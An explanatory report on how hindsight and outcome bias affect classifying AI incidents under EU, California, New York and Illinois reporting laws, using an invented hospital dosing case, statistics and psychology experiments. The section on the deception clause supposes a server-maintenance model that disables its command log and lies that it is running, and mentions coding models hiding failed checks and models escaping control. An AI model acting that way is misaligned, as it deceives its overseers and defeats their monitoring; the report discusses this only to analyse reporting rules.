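# Hindsight bias when classifying AI incidents against reporting thresholds

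## Hindsight bias, outcome bias and reporting thresholds: the basic ideas

AI incident reporting means telling a public authority about events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Laws adopted in the European Union and in US states such as California and New York require AI companies to report events that reach a stated level of seriousness. Whoever decides whether an event reaches that level often already knows how it ended. Psychologists have long studied how such knowledge affects judgement. The best-known effect is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand.

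An invented case shows the difficulty. A hospital uses an AI system to draft medication orders, which a pharmacist checks before a nurse gives the drug. The system reads a patient's weight of 132 pounds as 132 kilograms and drafts an order for a blood thinner at 2.2 times the right dose. No automatic limit stops the order, because many adults do weigh 132 kilograms. The pharmacist on duty happens to have met the patient the week before, remembers a slight woman, and cancels the order. In a second version of the case, the only difference is that the pharmacist on duty has never seen the patient. The order goes through, and the patient bleeds to death.

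The system made the same error both times, and the hospital had the same safeguards and knowledge on Monday morning. The caught error and the fatal error differ only in who was on shift. Existing rules conflict on whether the two errors belong in the same class, and the answer depends partly on what the class is for.

### Two biases

Suppose a reviewer has to estimate how likely it was, on Monday morning, that a wrong order would get past the staff and injure someone. The hospital's estimate at the time was 1 in 100. If the reviewer has heard about the death, reads the same papers and answers 1 in 5, they are probably showing hindsight bias.

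*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the psychological research, divides the bias into three levels. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement, as when the safety officer who wrote down 1% recalls having written 5%. Inevitability is a belief about the world, here that the mix-up was bound to kill the patient. Foreseeability is a belief about oneself, the feeling of having known all along that it would. Inevitability probably matters most for classifying an event, since the class describes the event and not the classifier's ability to predict it. Foreseeability becomes relevant when an authority then considers what the company should have expected.

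The bias can also distort judgments of the caught error, though this is easier to overlook. A reviewer who knows that the pharmacist stopped the order may come to feel that the check was always going to work, and put the danger below 1%.

Outcome bias is the separate mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. For example, two reviewers of the hospital's decision to rely on a single pharmacist's check might both accept that the chance of injury was 1%. The one who has read about the caught error calls the arrangement acceptable, while the one who has read about the death calls it reckless. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, explain that hindsight bias changes the probability a judge assigns to the outcome, whereas outcome bias changes the verdict on the decision even when everyone agrees on the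 probability. A reviewer who both overestimates the danger and condemns the decision for its result will be further off than either bias alone would explain.

Researchers usually test for these effects by comparing two groups, as Baruch Fischhoff did in the 1970s experiments that founded the field. One group judges a case without knowing its outcome (the foresight condition), while the other is told the outcome of the same case, often with instructions to ignore it (the hindsight condition).

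### What a reporting threshold does

A reporting threshold is the test an event must meet before someone has to report it to an authority. The person applying it generally works for the company that built, supplied or runs the AI system, because the laws make that company responsible for reporting. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the kind of harm, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU Act, a reportable event is a "serious incident", defined by the harm it leads to. The laws on frontier AI (the most capable general models) in California, New York and Illinois use the term "critical safety incident".

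In those first days a company may have some logs and a complaint but not yet have established the cause. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, therefore suggest that severe events may suit a phased duty, in which the company reports soon after it discovers the event and amends the report as it investigates. The first classification is then provisional, and a later change does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong.

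After receiving a report, the authority may share or publish the information, audit the company or take action against it. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of this process, learning how to prevent future events and holding someone responsible for past ones. The two are hard to combine in a single system because people who expect a fine have less reason to volunteer what they know. An event below the threshold may get no outside scrutiny. So if a company wrongly decides not to report an event, the authority has no chance to notice the mistake, as it would with an unnecessary report.

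A threshold that is too low swamps the authority with reports of little use, and companies can interpret a vague one so that they don't have to report. Wei and Heim give the example of some US states that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. One way to test a threshold's wording is to measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often people who independently classify the same event reach the same answer. High agreement suggests that the wording is clear, but it is weak evidence against hindsight bias, because raters who all know the outcome may all lean the same way.

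### Harm-based and risk-based triggers

An event meets a harm-based trigger only when a stated harm has occurred. It meets a risk-based trigger when it could have led to a stated harm, whether or not it did. The hospital would report only the fatal error under a trigger that required a death, but it would also report the caught one under a trigger that covered any error capable of causing a death.

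The caught error is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim distinguish near misses from hazards, which are conditions of a system. The hazard in the hospital was a weight field that accepted numbers without units, and it existed long before Monday. The line between near misses and harms is less clear. If the patient had received the double dose, bruised badly and needed two extra blood tests, some people would call that a harm and others a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues list this boundary among the field's open problems.

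The first EU directive on network security covered incidents with an actual adverse effect, and its successor, NIS 2, extends the reporting duty to significant incidents capable of causing harm (Schmitz-Berndt, 2023, *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive*). German law had already gone that far, so even an attack that the defences repelled could count. Schmitz-Berndt argues that the law should treat harmless and harmful incidents alike, because an authority that hears only about damage misjudges the threats. By that reasoning, the hospital's two errors should be treated alike, because they expose the same fault and need the same repair.

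Another argument for risk-based triggers is that the company cannot always see the harm. If someone steals the files that make up a trained model, the developer may detect the theft but never learn what the thief did with them. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose reporting before any harm is confirmed when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects. The dosing error would not qualify, because a 1% chance of injury is not "likely" and the hospital can see what happens to its own patients. Their framework, which was designed for international escalation, also has a separate near-miss criterion for closely averted incidents that reveal a fault affecting other systems. The caught error might meet that criterion,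 and it would be worth an alert if hospitals in other countries run the same software.

There are also reasons to treat the errors differently. A death leaves a family with a claim to an explanation, which a cancelled order does not. Near misses are far more common than harmful events in fields that count both, so including them all adds work. And two people can usually agree on whether a patient died, but they may disagree on whether a patient could have died.

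A harm-based trigger makes an incident's classification depend on luck by design, though someone must still judge whether the AI system led to the harm. A risk-based trigger removes much of the luck, but it requires someone to estimate, after the event, how dangerous the situation was. Hindsight bias distorts such estimates because the person making them already knows the outcome.

### Why a class may change once the outcome is known

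Retroactive reclassification means changing an event's recorded class after learning more about the event or its outcome. In a variation of the hospital case, the patient receives the double dose on Monday and seems well, and the hospital records the event as minor. On Thursday she dies of a bleed, and on Friday someone changes the record to "serious". There are four different explanations for this change.

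One is biased judgement. The hospital's threshold depends on how dangerous the error was. Colleagues had put the danger on Monday at 1%, but the reviewer now puts it at 20%, and the only new information about Monday is the outcome.

The rule may instead count only harm. No harm was known on Monday, but some was known by Thursday. The reviewer has not re-estimated anything and has made no error. An objection to the result is therefore an objection to the rule, and training the reviewer to resist hindsight would not change the result.

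New facts about the event may also justify a higher class. Investigators go through the logs and find that the system had confused pounds and kilograms in forty other orders that month, none of which hurt anyone. The fault was more widespread than the hospital had thought, which would have justified a higher class even if the patient had lived. But the investigators checked the logs because the patient died. Baron and Hershey observe that commissions of inquiry do not usually examine policies that turned out well. The same holds for near misses, so the facts that would raise their class may be in a log that no one reads. Each reclassification can then be sound while the set of classified events as a whole is still skewed towards bad outcomes.

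Finally, the hospital may have changed its threshold deliberately. In response to the death, its managers decide that every unit error in an order for a blood thinner now counts as serious. This can be sensible. According to Roese and Vohs, knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for present and future action, but becomes a source of error when people use it to judge what someone could have known in the past. If the managers also apply the new threshold to old records, they should say so, because the count of serious events will rise even though the events themselves haven't changed.

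The record seldom shows which of these explanations is right. An entry that reads "minor, changed to serious" fits all four, and several may be true at once. Telling them apart requires the wording of the threshold at the time of each classification, the date each fact came to light and, if possible, the judgement of someone who has seen the same facts but does not know the outcome.

### An outcome is also evidence

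A careful reviewer should still take the death into account, because an outcome is evidence about the world. A small calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

The quantity of interest is the failure rate of the hospital's checks, meaning the share of wrong orders that get past the staff and injure a patient. The hospital's estimate was 1%, but it was unsure of this. Statisticians often express such uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which for present purposes works like a tally with two columns. A Beta(1,99) distribution treats the hospital's prior knowledge as if it had watched 100 wrong orders, of which 1 injured a patient and 99 did not. The estimated rate is the first number divided by the sum of both:

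1 / (1 + 99) = 1%

Each new case adds one to the column where it belongs. After the fatal error the tally stands at 2 and 99:

2 / (2 + 99) = 2/101 ≈ 2%

After the caught error, it would stand at 1 and 100, giving 1/101, or just under 1%. So ordinary learning should lead a reviewer who knows about the death to put the checks' failure rate about twice as high as a reviewer who knows only about the caught error would.

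How far the estimate should move depends on how much the hospital already knew. If its 1% had rested on the equivalent of 10,000 wrong orders, one more injury would raise it only to 1.01%. Baron and Hershey make the same point with playing cards. Each draw is informative to someone who knows nothing about the deck, but not to someone who knows that it is an ordinary deck and that each card is put back after it is drawn. The estimate also has to count the uneventful cases. With the forty harmless orders from the logs included, the estimate after the death is 2 in 141, or 1.4%.

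The foresight figure is a separate quantity. It is the chance of failure a careful person could have estimated on Monday morning from the information then available, and here it was 1%. A death on Thursday doesn't change that figure, so the hospital can consistently hold that the failure rate now looks like 2% and that 1% was the right estimate on Monday.

Bias here means a change in the foresight figure, or a larger change in the failure rate than the evidence warrants. The reviewer who answered 1 in 5 shows both. A single death would justify raising the failure rate from 1% to 20% only if the original estimate had rested on evidence equivalent to about four wrong orders.

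In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden challenges part of this picture. He accepts that an outcome does not change how strongly the earlier evidence supported it. But reviewers are often unsure what that evidence was, since a short file leaves out much of what the people involved had seen. They may also be unsure what it implied. In both cases the outcome is a clue, because evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly argues that a bad outcome can be a sign of a bad decision, and that courts should weigh it as evidence in trials.

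The objection has force. Suppose a reviewer cannot tell whether the hospital's data, properly analysed, supported a figure of 1% or 10%, and thinks the two equally plausible. The reviewer's estimate is then the average, 5.5%. A death is ten times as likely if 10% was correct, so after learning of one the reviewer should put the odds at ten to one in favour of 10%, which raises the estimate to about 9%. The foresight figure has not changed, but the reviewer has good reason to revise their estimate of it. The estimate would stay at 1% only if the reviewer knew both what information the hospital had and that it supported 1%.

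Hedden calls this defence of hindsight partial and accepts that people can shift their estimates further than the evidence warrants, or shift them for the sake of their self-esteem. The reviewer undecided between 1% and 10% cannot justify an estimate of 20%, because no weighted average of those two figures exceeds 10%.

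## What the rules and databases count as serious

An inflated estimate of danger matters most where a rule's threshold depends on risk. The AI reporting laws adopted so far mostly base their thresholds on harm, but several also include a risk criterion that is easy to miss in a summary.

### The EU AI Act

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results. Sidhu and colleagues reproduce them in full: death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Because "leads to" applies to all four, the hospital in the previous section would, under that definition alone, have to report the fatal dosing error but not the caught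 one.

The item on fundamental rights differs from the others because the breach of the obligation itself counts as the result. If an AI system rejects job applicants because of their ethnicity, the event can qualify even if nobody can show what the applicants lost.

Article 73 sets deadlines for companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The limit is 2 days for a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. A company must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so it may have to judge a probability even after harm has occurred. An incident's classification can also change before the deadline. If an error injures a patient who then dies on the sixth day, the limit falls from 15 days to 10. To allow for this uncertainty, Article 73 lets companies send an incomplete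 report and complete it later.

The infrastructure item is harder to apply in time. Two days into a power failure, engineers may not know whether the damage is irreversible, so the company has to make a prediction. An official who reviews the decision a month later will know whether the grid recovered, and may find it hard to imagine how uncertain the company was.

In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidance on these duties that gives "indirectly" a broad meaning. For example, if a doctor relies on a faulty AI analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment, the patient's injury still counts.

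An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 73 applies to the suppliers of those systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates.

Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, separately requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. The deadlines are set out in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. These deadlines match those in Article 73, but signatories also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 5 days. Article 3(49) would cover such a theft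 only after it had led to one of the four results. Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved.

### One definition in three American states

California's law of September 2025 has become the model for New York and Illinois. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

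- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- "Loss of control" of a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result.
- A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

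Only the clause on deception can apply before any harm has occurred. The clause on unauthorized transfer or modification of the weights requires an injury, so a developer that finds its model copied onto a stranger's server has nothing to report under that clause until someone is hurt. Summaries of the law sometimes suggest otherwise. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, for example, lists unauthorized transfer or modification of the weights as reportable without mentioning injury.

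The clause on catastrophic risk is less purely harm-based than it looks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
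- a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evasion of the developer's or user's control.

A company applying this clause already knows that a disaster happened and must decide whether the risk of it was foreseeable. Hindsight bias should make the company more likely to say yes, and so to report. But the company may also have a reason to say no, because admitting that the disaster was foreseeable could be costly in a later lawsuit.

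The text is also unclear about how much harm must occur. If a cyberattack by an unsupervised model could have killed hundreds of people but killed three, one reader might say that the catastrophic risk had partly materialised, and another that it had not materialised at all. The text supports the second reading slightly better, since it defines the risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

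Under SB 53's clause on loss of control, a single injury is enough, but property damage does not count. The law does not define "loss of control". On the strict reading, if a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the event would fall under neither clause.

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law repeat California's four clauses almost word for word, so they share any weakness in its wording (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, engrossed bill text). Both take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

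### The clause on deception

Suppose a developer uses its model to maintain the company's servers. The model switches off a log of its commands and tells the engineers that the log is still running. An engineer notices two days later, and nothing else has gone wrong.

The company can establish most of what the clause requires by investigating whether the false statement was a technique or a mere error, whether the log was part of its monitoring, and whether the model was in an evaluation at the time. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else may still fall under the clause. This distinction matters for events like the 2026 breaches by AI agents under test, described in a later section.

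The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Logs can't settle this. Someone has to judge whether a model that hides its commands makes a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths materially more likely, and SB 53 gives no figure for "materially".

The statute also does not specify a baseline for judging whether risk has increased. If the baseline is the developer's own earlier estimate, a company that had always expected its model to deceive people would learn little from one more instance and might conclude that the risk had not increased, while a company that had trusted its model would have to revise its estimate sharply and report the incident. The developer with the worse opinion of its own model would then have the lighter duty. A more sensible baseline would be the risk if the model had not behaved this way.

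Hindsight probably makes reporting less likely here. If the deception had led to an injury, the company could probably report the event as a loss of control without estimating catastrophic risk. The estimate therefore matters mainly when the deception has hurt no one, and the people making the estimate usually know no one was hurt. As with the caught dosing error, they may come to feel that the safeguards were always going to work.

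### When the clock starts

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, and New York gives them 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. On that wording alone, a company could have delayed the deadline by delaying its determination. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) closes this gap by also starting the 72 hours when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois text uses only the reasonable-belief standard.

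This improves the rule, but it also allows hindsight bias. If a state later accuses a company of reporting late, an official who knows what the early signs turned out to mean has to decide on which day the facts became sufficient. An odd server log may look like adequate grounds for belief once the official knows that it recorded a theft, even if it was one of hundreds that week. The stakes are moderate, since SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

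A company also has to learn of the harm. Developers monitor their own systems, but injuries usually happen elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

All three laws set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for disclosing an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but only when a critical safety incident poses the risk. Stolen weights that create such a risk do not qualify under the clause on theft until they have injured someone. Developers can be required to give a warning before the first injury if the event meets the clause on deception, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised but has so far damaged only property. In other cases, they have to disclose the risk of further injuries only after someone has been injured.

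A developer that learns more after reporting "may" file an amended report, but none of the three laws requires it to. When reporting, the developer is asked to give the reasons the incident qualifies, which helps anyone who later wants to reconstruct the judgement. There is no matching record when a company decides that an event does not qualify. If the hospital's managers worked under such a rule, the authority would receive their reasoning about the death but not their reasoning about the near miss, which they might not have written down.

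Developers and members of the public can both report incidents to California's emergency office, Cal OES, through a portal linked from its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders will mostly see them through annual anonymised summaries, which start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

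### How the triggers narrowed

The California Legislature first passed a much more risk-based definition in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill would have required reports of any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no such harm had occurred. The increased risk had to come from autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use of the model to cause critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or something comparably grave.

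Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, not to its definition of an incident. He then convened a working group whose recommendations led to SB 53.

The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, covered routes similar to those in the vetoed bill and required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A later text, preserved in the legal database Counsel Stack, added "a known incidence of critical harm" as an alternative. Sidhu and colleagues describe the earlier New York version as tied to thresholds of critical harm. The thresholds did define critical harm, but a company would have had to report evidence that such harm had become more likely. The 2026 amendment replaced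 this test with California's four clauses.

SB 53 changed during the summer of 2025. The July version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *SB 53* (2025), made theft of a model's weights reportable even if no one was injured, and deception of the developer reportable even without any finding about risk. Loss of control was reportable if it damaged property. The committee also proposed adding the first time a model reached a danger threshold set by its developer.

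By September the bill was narrower. The second *SB 53* analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including limiting some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

| Event | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Higher risk of critical harm | The theft alone | Death or bodily injury |
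| Loss of control | Higher risk of critical harm | Death, injury or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Higher risk of critical harm, if the behaviour was unrequested or a control failed | The deception alone | Materially increased catastrophic risk |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Not listed | Proposed by the committee | Not listed |

### Reasons for and against narrow triggers

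Trade groups argued for narrower rules in letters to the committee. The California Chamber of Commerce and other groups asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and to recognize that a company may not know within 15 days what happened. They added that a developer with no control over other companies' systems cannot report what those companies do with its model. The Chamber of Progress warned that companies might face investigation over "what a model might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done".

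Hindsight bias lends some support to that warning. Officials who know of a later disaster may fault a company for missing a risk that was not apparent at the time, whereas a rule about deaths requires less judgment from them.

But clarity does not explain the changes to SB 53 very well, because the amendments narrowed the clauses on theft and deception without making either easier to apply. The July clause on theft was already clear, since it depended only on whether someone had gained unauthorised access to the weights. The enacted clause also depends on what that access caused, which may take years to establish. The July clause on deception likewise named an act, and the final version added a judgement about catastrophic risk.

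The burden of reporting is a better explanation. Read literally, "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening a folder with the wrong permissions, and a deception clause with no minimum threshold could cover many minor cases of a coding model hiding a failed check. An office that received hundreds of such reports might miss the important one. Legislators could have addressed this by, for instance, excluding access contained within the company's own staff while keeping theft by outsiders reportable.

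The governor's working group pointed out that governments in other fields collect reports of near misses as well as injuries, and combine them to learn about hazards. SB 53's findings similarly describe incident reporting as a way to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A reporting requirement that applies only after a death is poorly suited to that aim, because by then the risk is no longer emerging.

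California's triggers for incident reports are narrow, but the law provides other channels for information about risk. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law also protects employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has been hurt. These channels may cover some of what the incident definition leaves out. But neither replaces a duty to report a particular theft by a deadline, because a summary describes the developer's general view of its models and a disclosure depends on one person's willingness to come forward.

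### A fault that recurs 200 times

A small calculation shows how much a harm-based trigger leaves to chance. Suppose the hospital's software confuses pounds and kilograms 200 times in a year, and each wrong order has a 0.5% chance of causing severe harm. The average is one severe injury a year. If the orders are independent, the chance that none of them causes severe harm is:

0.995^200 ≈ 0.37

So there is a 37% chance that a trigger requiring severe harm produces no report, a 37% chance of exactly one injury and a 26% chance of two or more. If ten hospitals ran the same software with the same fault, about four would have nothing to report, four would report once and two would report more than once. If an authority ranked the hospitals by their number of reports, the differences in rank would be due to chance.

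Waiting for a severe injury also delays reporting, because one becomes more likely than not only after 139 wrong orders. If the trigger covered errors capable of causing severe harm, the hospital could report the first wrong order it caught.

The absence of a reported injury is also weak evidence of safety. If the chance of severe harm were 1.5% per order, three times as high, a hospital would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 200 orders without an injury. The figure of 37% also assumes that every hospital is equally good at catching errors. If half of them had a 0.1% chance of severe harm per order and half had 0.9%, the average would be unchanged, but the share with nothing to report would rise to about 49%. Roughly one in six of those hospitals would be from the higher-risk half.

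This doesn't mean that the hospital should send 200 reports. The second report shows that the error was not a one-off, but the last hundred add very little. A rule could require one report per fault, with a running count. The hospital would then have to decide which errors came from the same fault, and two reviewers could disagree. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many among the field's open problems.

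### What the public databases record

Public databases mostly define incidents more broadly than reporting laws do, and they collect many events that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The caught dosing error would qualify, and so would an allegation that later proved false. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a separate category, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The weight field that accepted numbers without units would be an issue until an order went wrong.

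Under the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as under the EU's, an AI system must have led to a harm for an event to be an incident, but most of the harms the OECD lists need not be serious. If a patient bruised after a double dose, that would be an OECD incident but probably not an EU one. The OECD separately classifies events that could plausibly lead to an incident as "hazards". The caught error is therefore an incident in one database and a hazard in the other, so comparing their totals requires first checking whether hazards are included.

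A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, counts events that cause or could cause harm, but only if they become public. The other two largely share this limit in practice because they draw heavily on the press. Newspapers seldom cover near misses such as a cancelled medication order, so a database can define the category broadly and still contain few examples.

Different people may label the same event in a database differently. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because its founders assumed that reasonable people would disagree. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole collection. One scheme lets people mark an event's technical cause as "known" or "potential". Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates harms that have occurred from harms that may yet occur. Such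 labels show how sure someone was at the time, which makes later corrections easier to follow.

Later developments usually go into the existing record. The AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event under one incident number, so an article about a lawsuit or a death can be filed with the first article about a malfunction. This avoids counting one event twice, but anyone who classifies an old event reads about the malfunction and its consequences together, much like a participant in the hindsight condition of an experiment. Because the reports carry publication dates, a researcher could hide everything published after the first week and ask someone else to classify the event from what is left.

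### Counts when a threshold moves

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Part of the rise may reflect more harm, but wider use of AI, more press interest and more volunteers submitting articles would also raise the figure. The OECD's monitor produces much larger totals because its software collects and groups news stories automatically.

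Changing a reporting threshold can change the number of reports even if the incidents themselves stay the same. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. In June 2025 it narrowed the requirement, so that a crash involving driver assistance was no longer reportable merely because a vehicle needed towing. Any fall in reports after that date could come from the narrower requirement rather than from safer cars.

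Researchers can correct for such a change only by applying the new, narrower test to the older crash reports, which record injuries, airbag deployments and towing. They cannot apply the old test to the newer period, because the crashes it would have added are missing from the data. California will have the same problem of missing data if it restores the July 2025 clause on stolen weights. Reported thefts would probably rise, but analysts could not tell whether theft itself had become more common, because the reports from earlier years cover only thefts that injured someone.

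## Laboratory experiments on knowing the outcome

Several of the rules above require someone to judge, after an event, how likely a disaster was or when the early signs became sufficient. Psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome shifts such judgements, mostly by giving students short accounts of events they had never heard of.

### Fischhoff's experiments

The founding experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words. One passage described the war that British forces in India began against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. The others described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy.

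Each passage came with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same passage plus a final sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. In three of these groups the sentence was false. They then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the information in the passage. These were the results for the Gurka war among English-speaking students:

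| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 of these comparisons across six such tests. In all 24, the students who knew the ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Hearing that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and the effect was stronger for endings that had seemed unlikely. But no ending started below 6%, so the experiment included nothing as improbable as the hospital's 1%.

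The table makes the effect look larger than it usually was. The paper gives figures for only four of the six tests, and the average shift in those four is 13.5 points. The average across all six is 10.8 points, so the other two must have averaged only about 5.

These results do not prove that the students made a mistake. By Hedden's argument, a reader who learns that the British won can reasonably conclude that the passage gave more reason to expect a British win than it had seemed to. Fischhoff also accepted that people might be learning something from the outcome.

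The results of his second experiment are harder to defend in this way. He gave 80 other students the endings and asked them to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened. The right answer was roughly what the uninformed students had said. The informed students still overestimated the likelihood of the ending they had read, by 9.2 points on average and in 13 of 16 comparisons, so the instruction to ignore the ending had very little effect. The average shift was smallest for the Gurka war, at about 1 point, a difference that Fischhoff attributed to chance.

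In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending. The guessers who knew an ending overestimated these answers by 8.7 points on average. Of the three tasks, this one most resembles that of an official deciding what a company's engineers could have concluded from their logs.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale of importance, students who believed the British had won gave an average of 5.8 to the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. The average was 4.1 among students who believed the Gurkas had won and 4.3 among those who knew no ending. Someone reviewing a theft of model weights could likewise judge an odd server log more important than it seemed at the time. Fischhoff suggests that as soon as people hear the ending, they merge it with what they already know about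 the event, and so do not notice that their view has changed.

### Replications

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. They found the bias again, and the groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). Psychologists usually call that a medium-sized effect.

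FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists two other failed attempts to replicate the original experiment. Pinto (2024) found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, and Seda and colleagues (2025) concluded that the experiment replicates poorly. Both studies also examined depressive symptoms, so they may be related.

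The two studies that did not find the bias may have been too small to detect it, so their size matters when weighing them against the one that did. If the true effect is 0.35 standard deviations, about the average in the wider literature, an experiment needs some 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and a smaller study could easily miss it. Still, the two results are a reason not to expect every reviewer to show the bias every time.

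*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* provides a different kind of counter-evidence. The same people rated events before and after learning how they ended. Afterwards, they rated the outcomes 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable. Only their memory showed hindsight bias, with recalled expectations moving 7.2 points towards the actual outcome. Of the three levels that Roese and Vohs describe, inevitability matters most for classification, and here it changed in the opposite direction to hindsight bias. An outcome can apparently surprise people enough to seem less predictable than it did before.

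### What a small effect does to a borderline case

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgement. They called this small, and noted that almanac-style general-knowledge questions can produce unusually large effects. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) later combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two figures are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations.

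A shift of that size matters mostly for borderline events. Suppose 100 reviewers independently estimate the danger of an incident, and 50 of them would place it above the reporting threshold without knowing the outcome. If their estimates follow a bell curve, moving all of them up by 0.35 standard deviations raises that number from 50 to about 64. The larger effect that Chen and colleagues found would raise it to about 73. But if only 2 of the 100 would have reported the incident without knowing the outcome, the smaller shift raises the number to about 4.

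Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might alter the decisions of anywhere from 0% of people to an upper limit of 7% to 27%. That limit depends on how familiar the task is and what people learn about the outcome. The 14 reviewers who change their answer in the first case fit this estimate.

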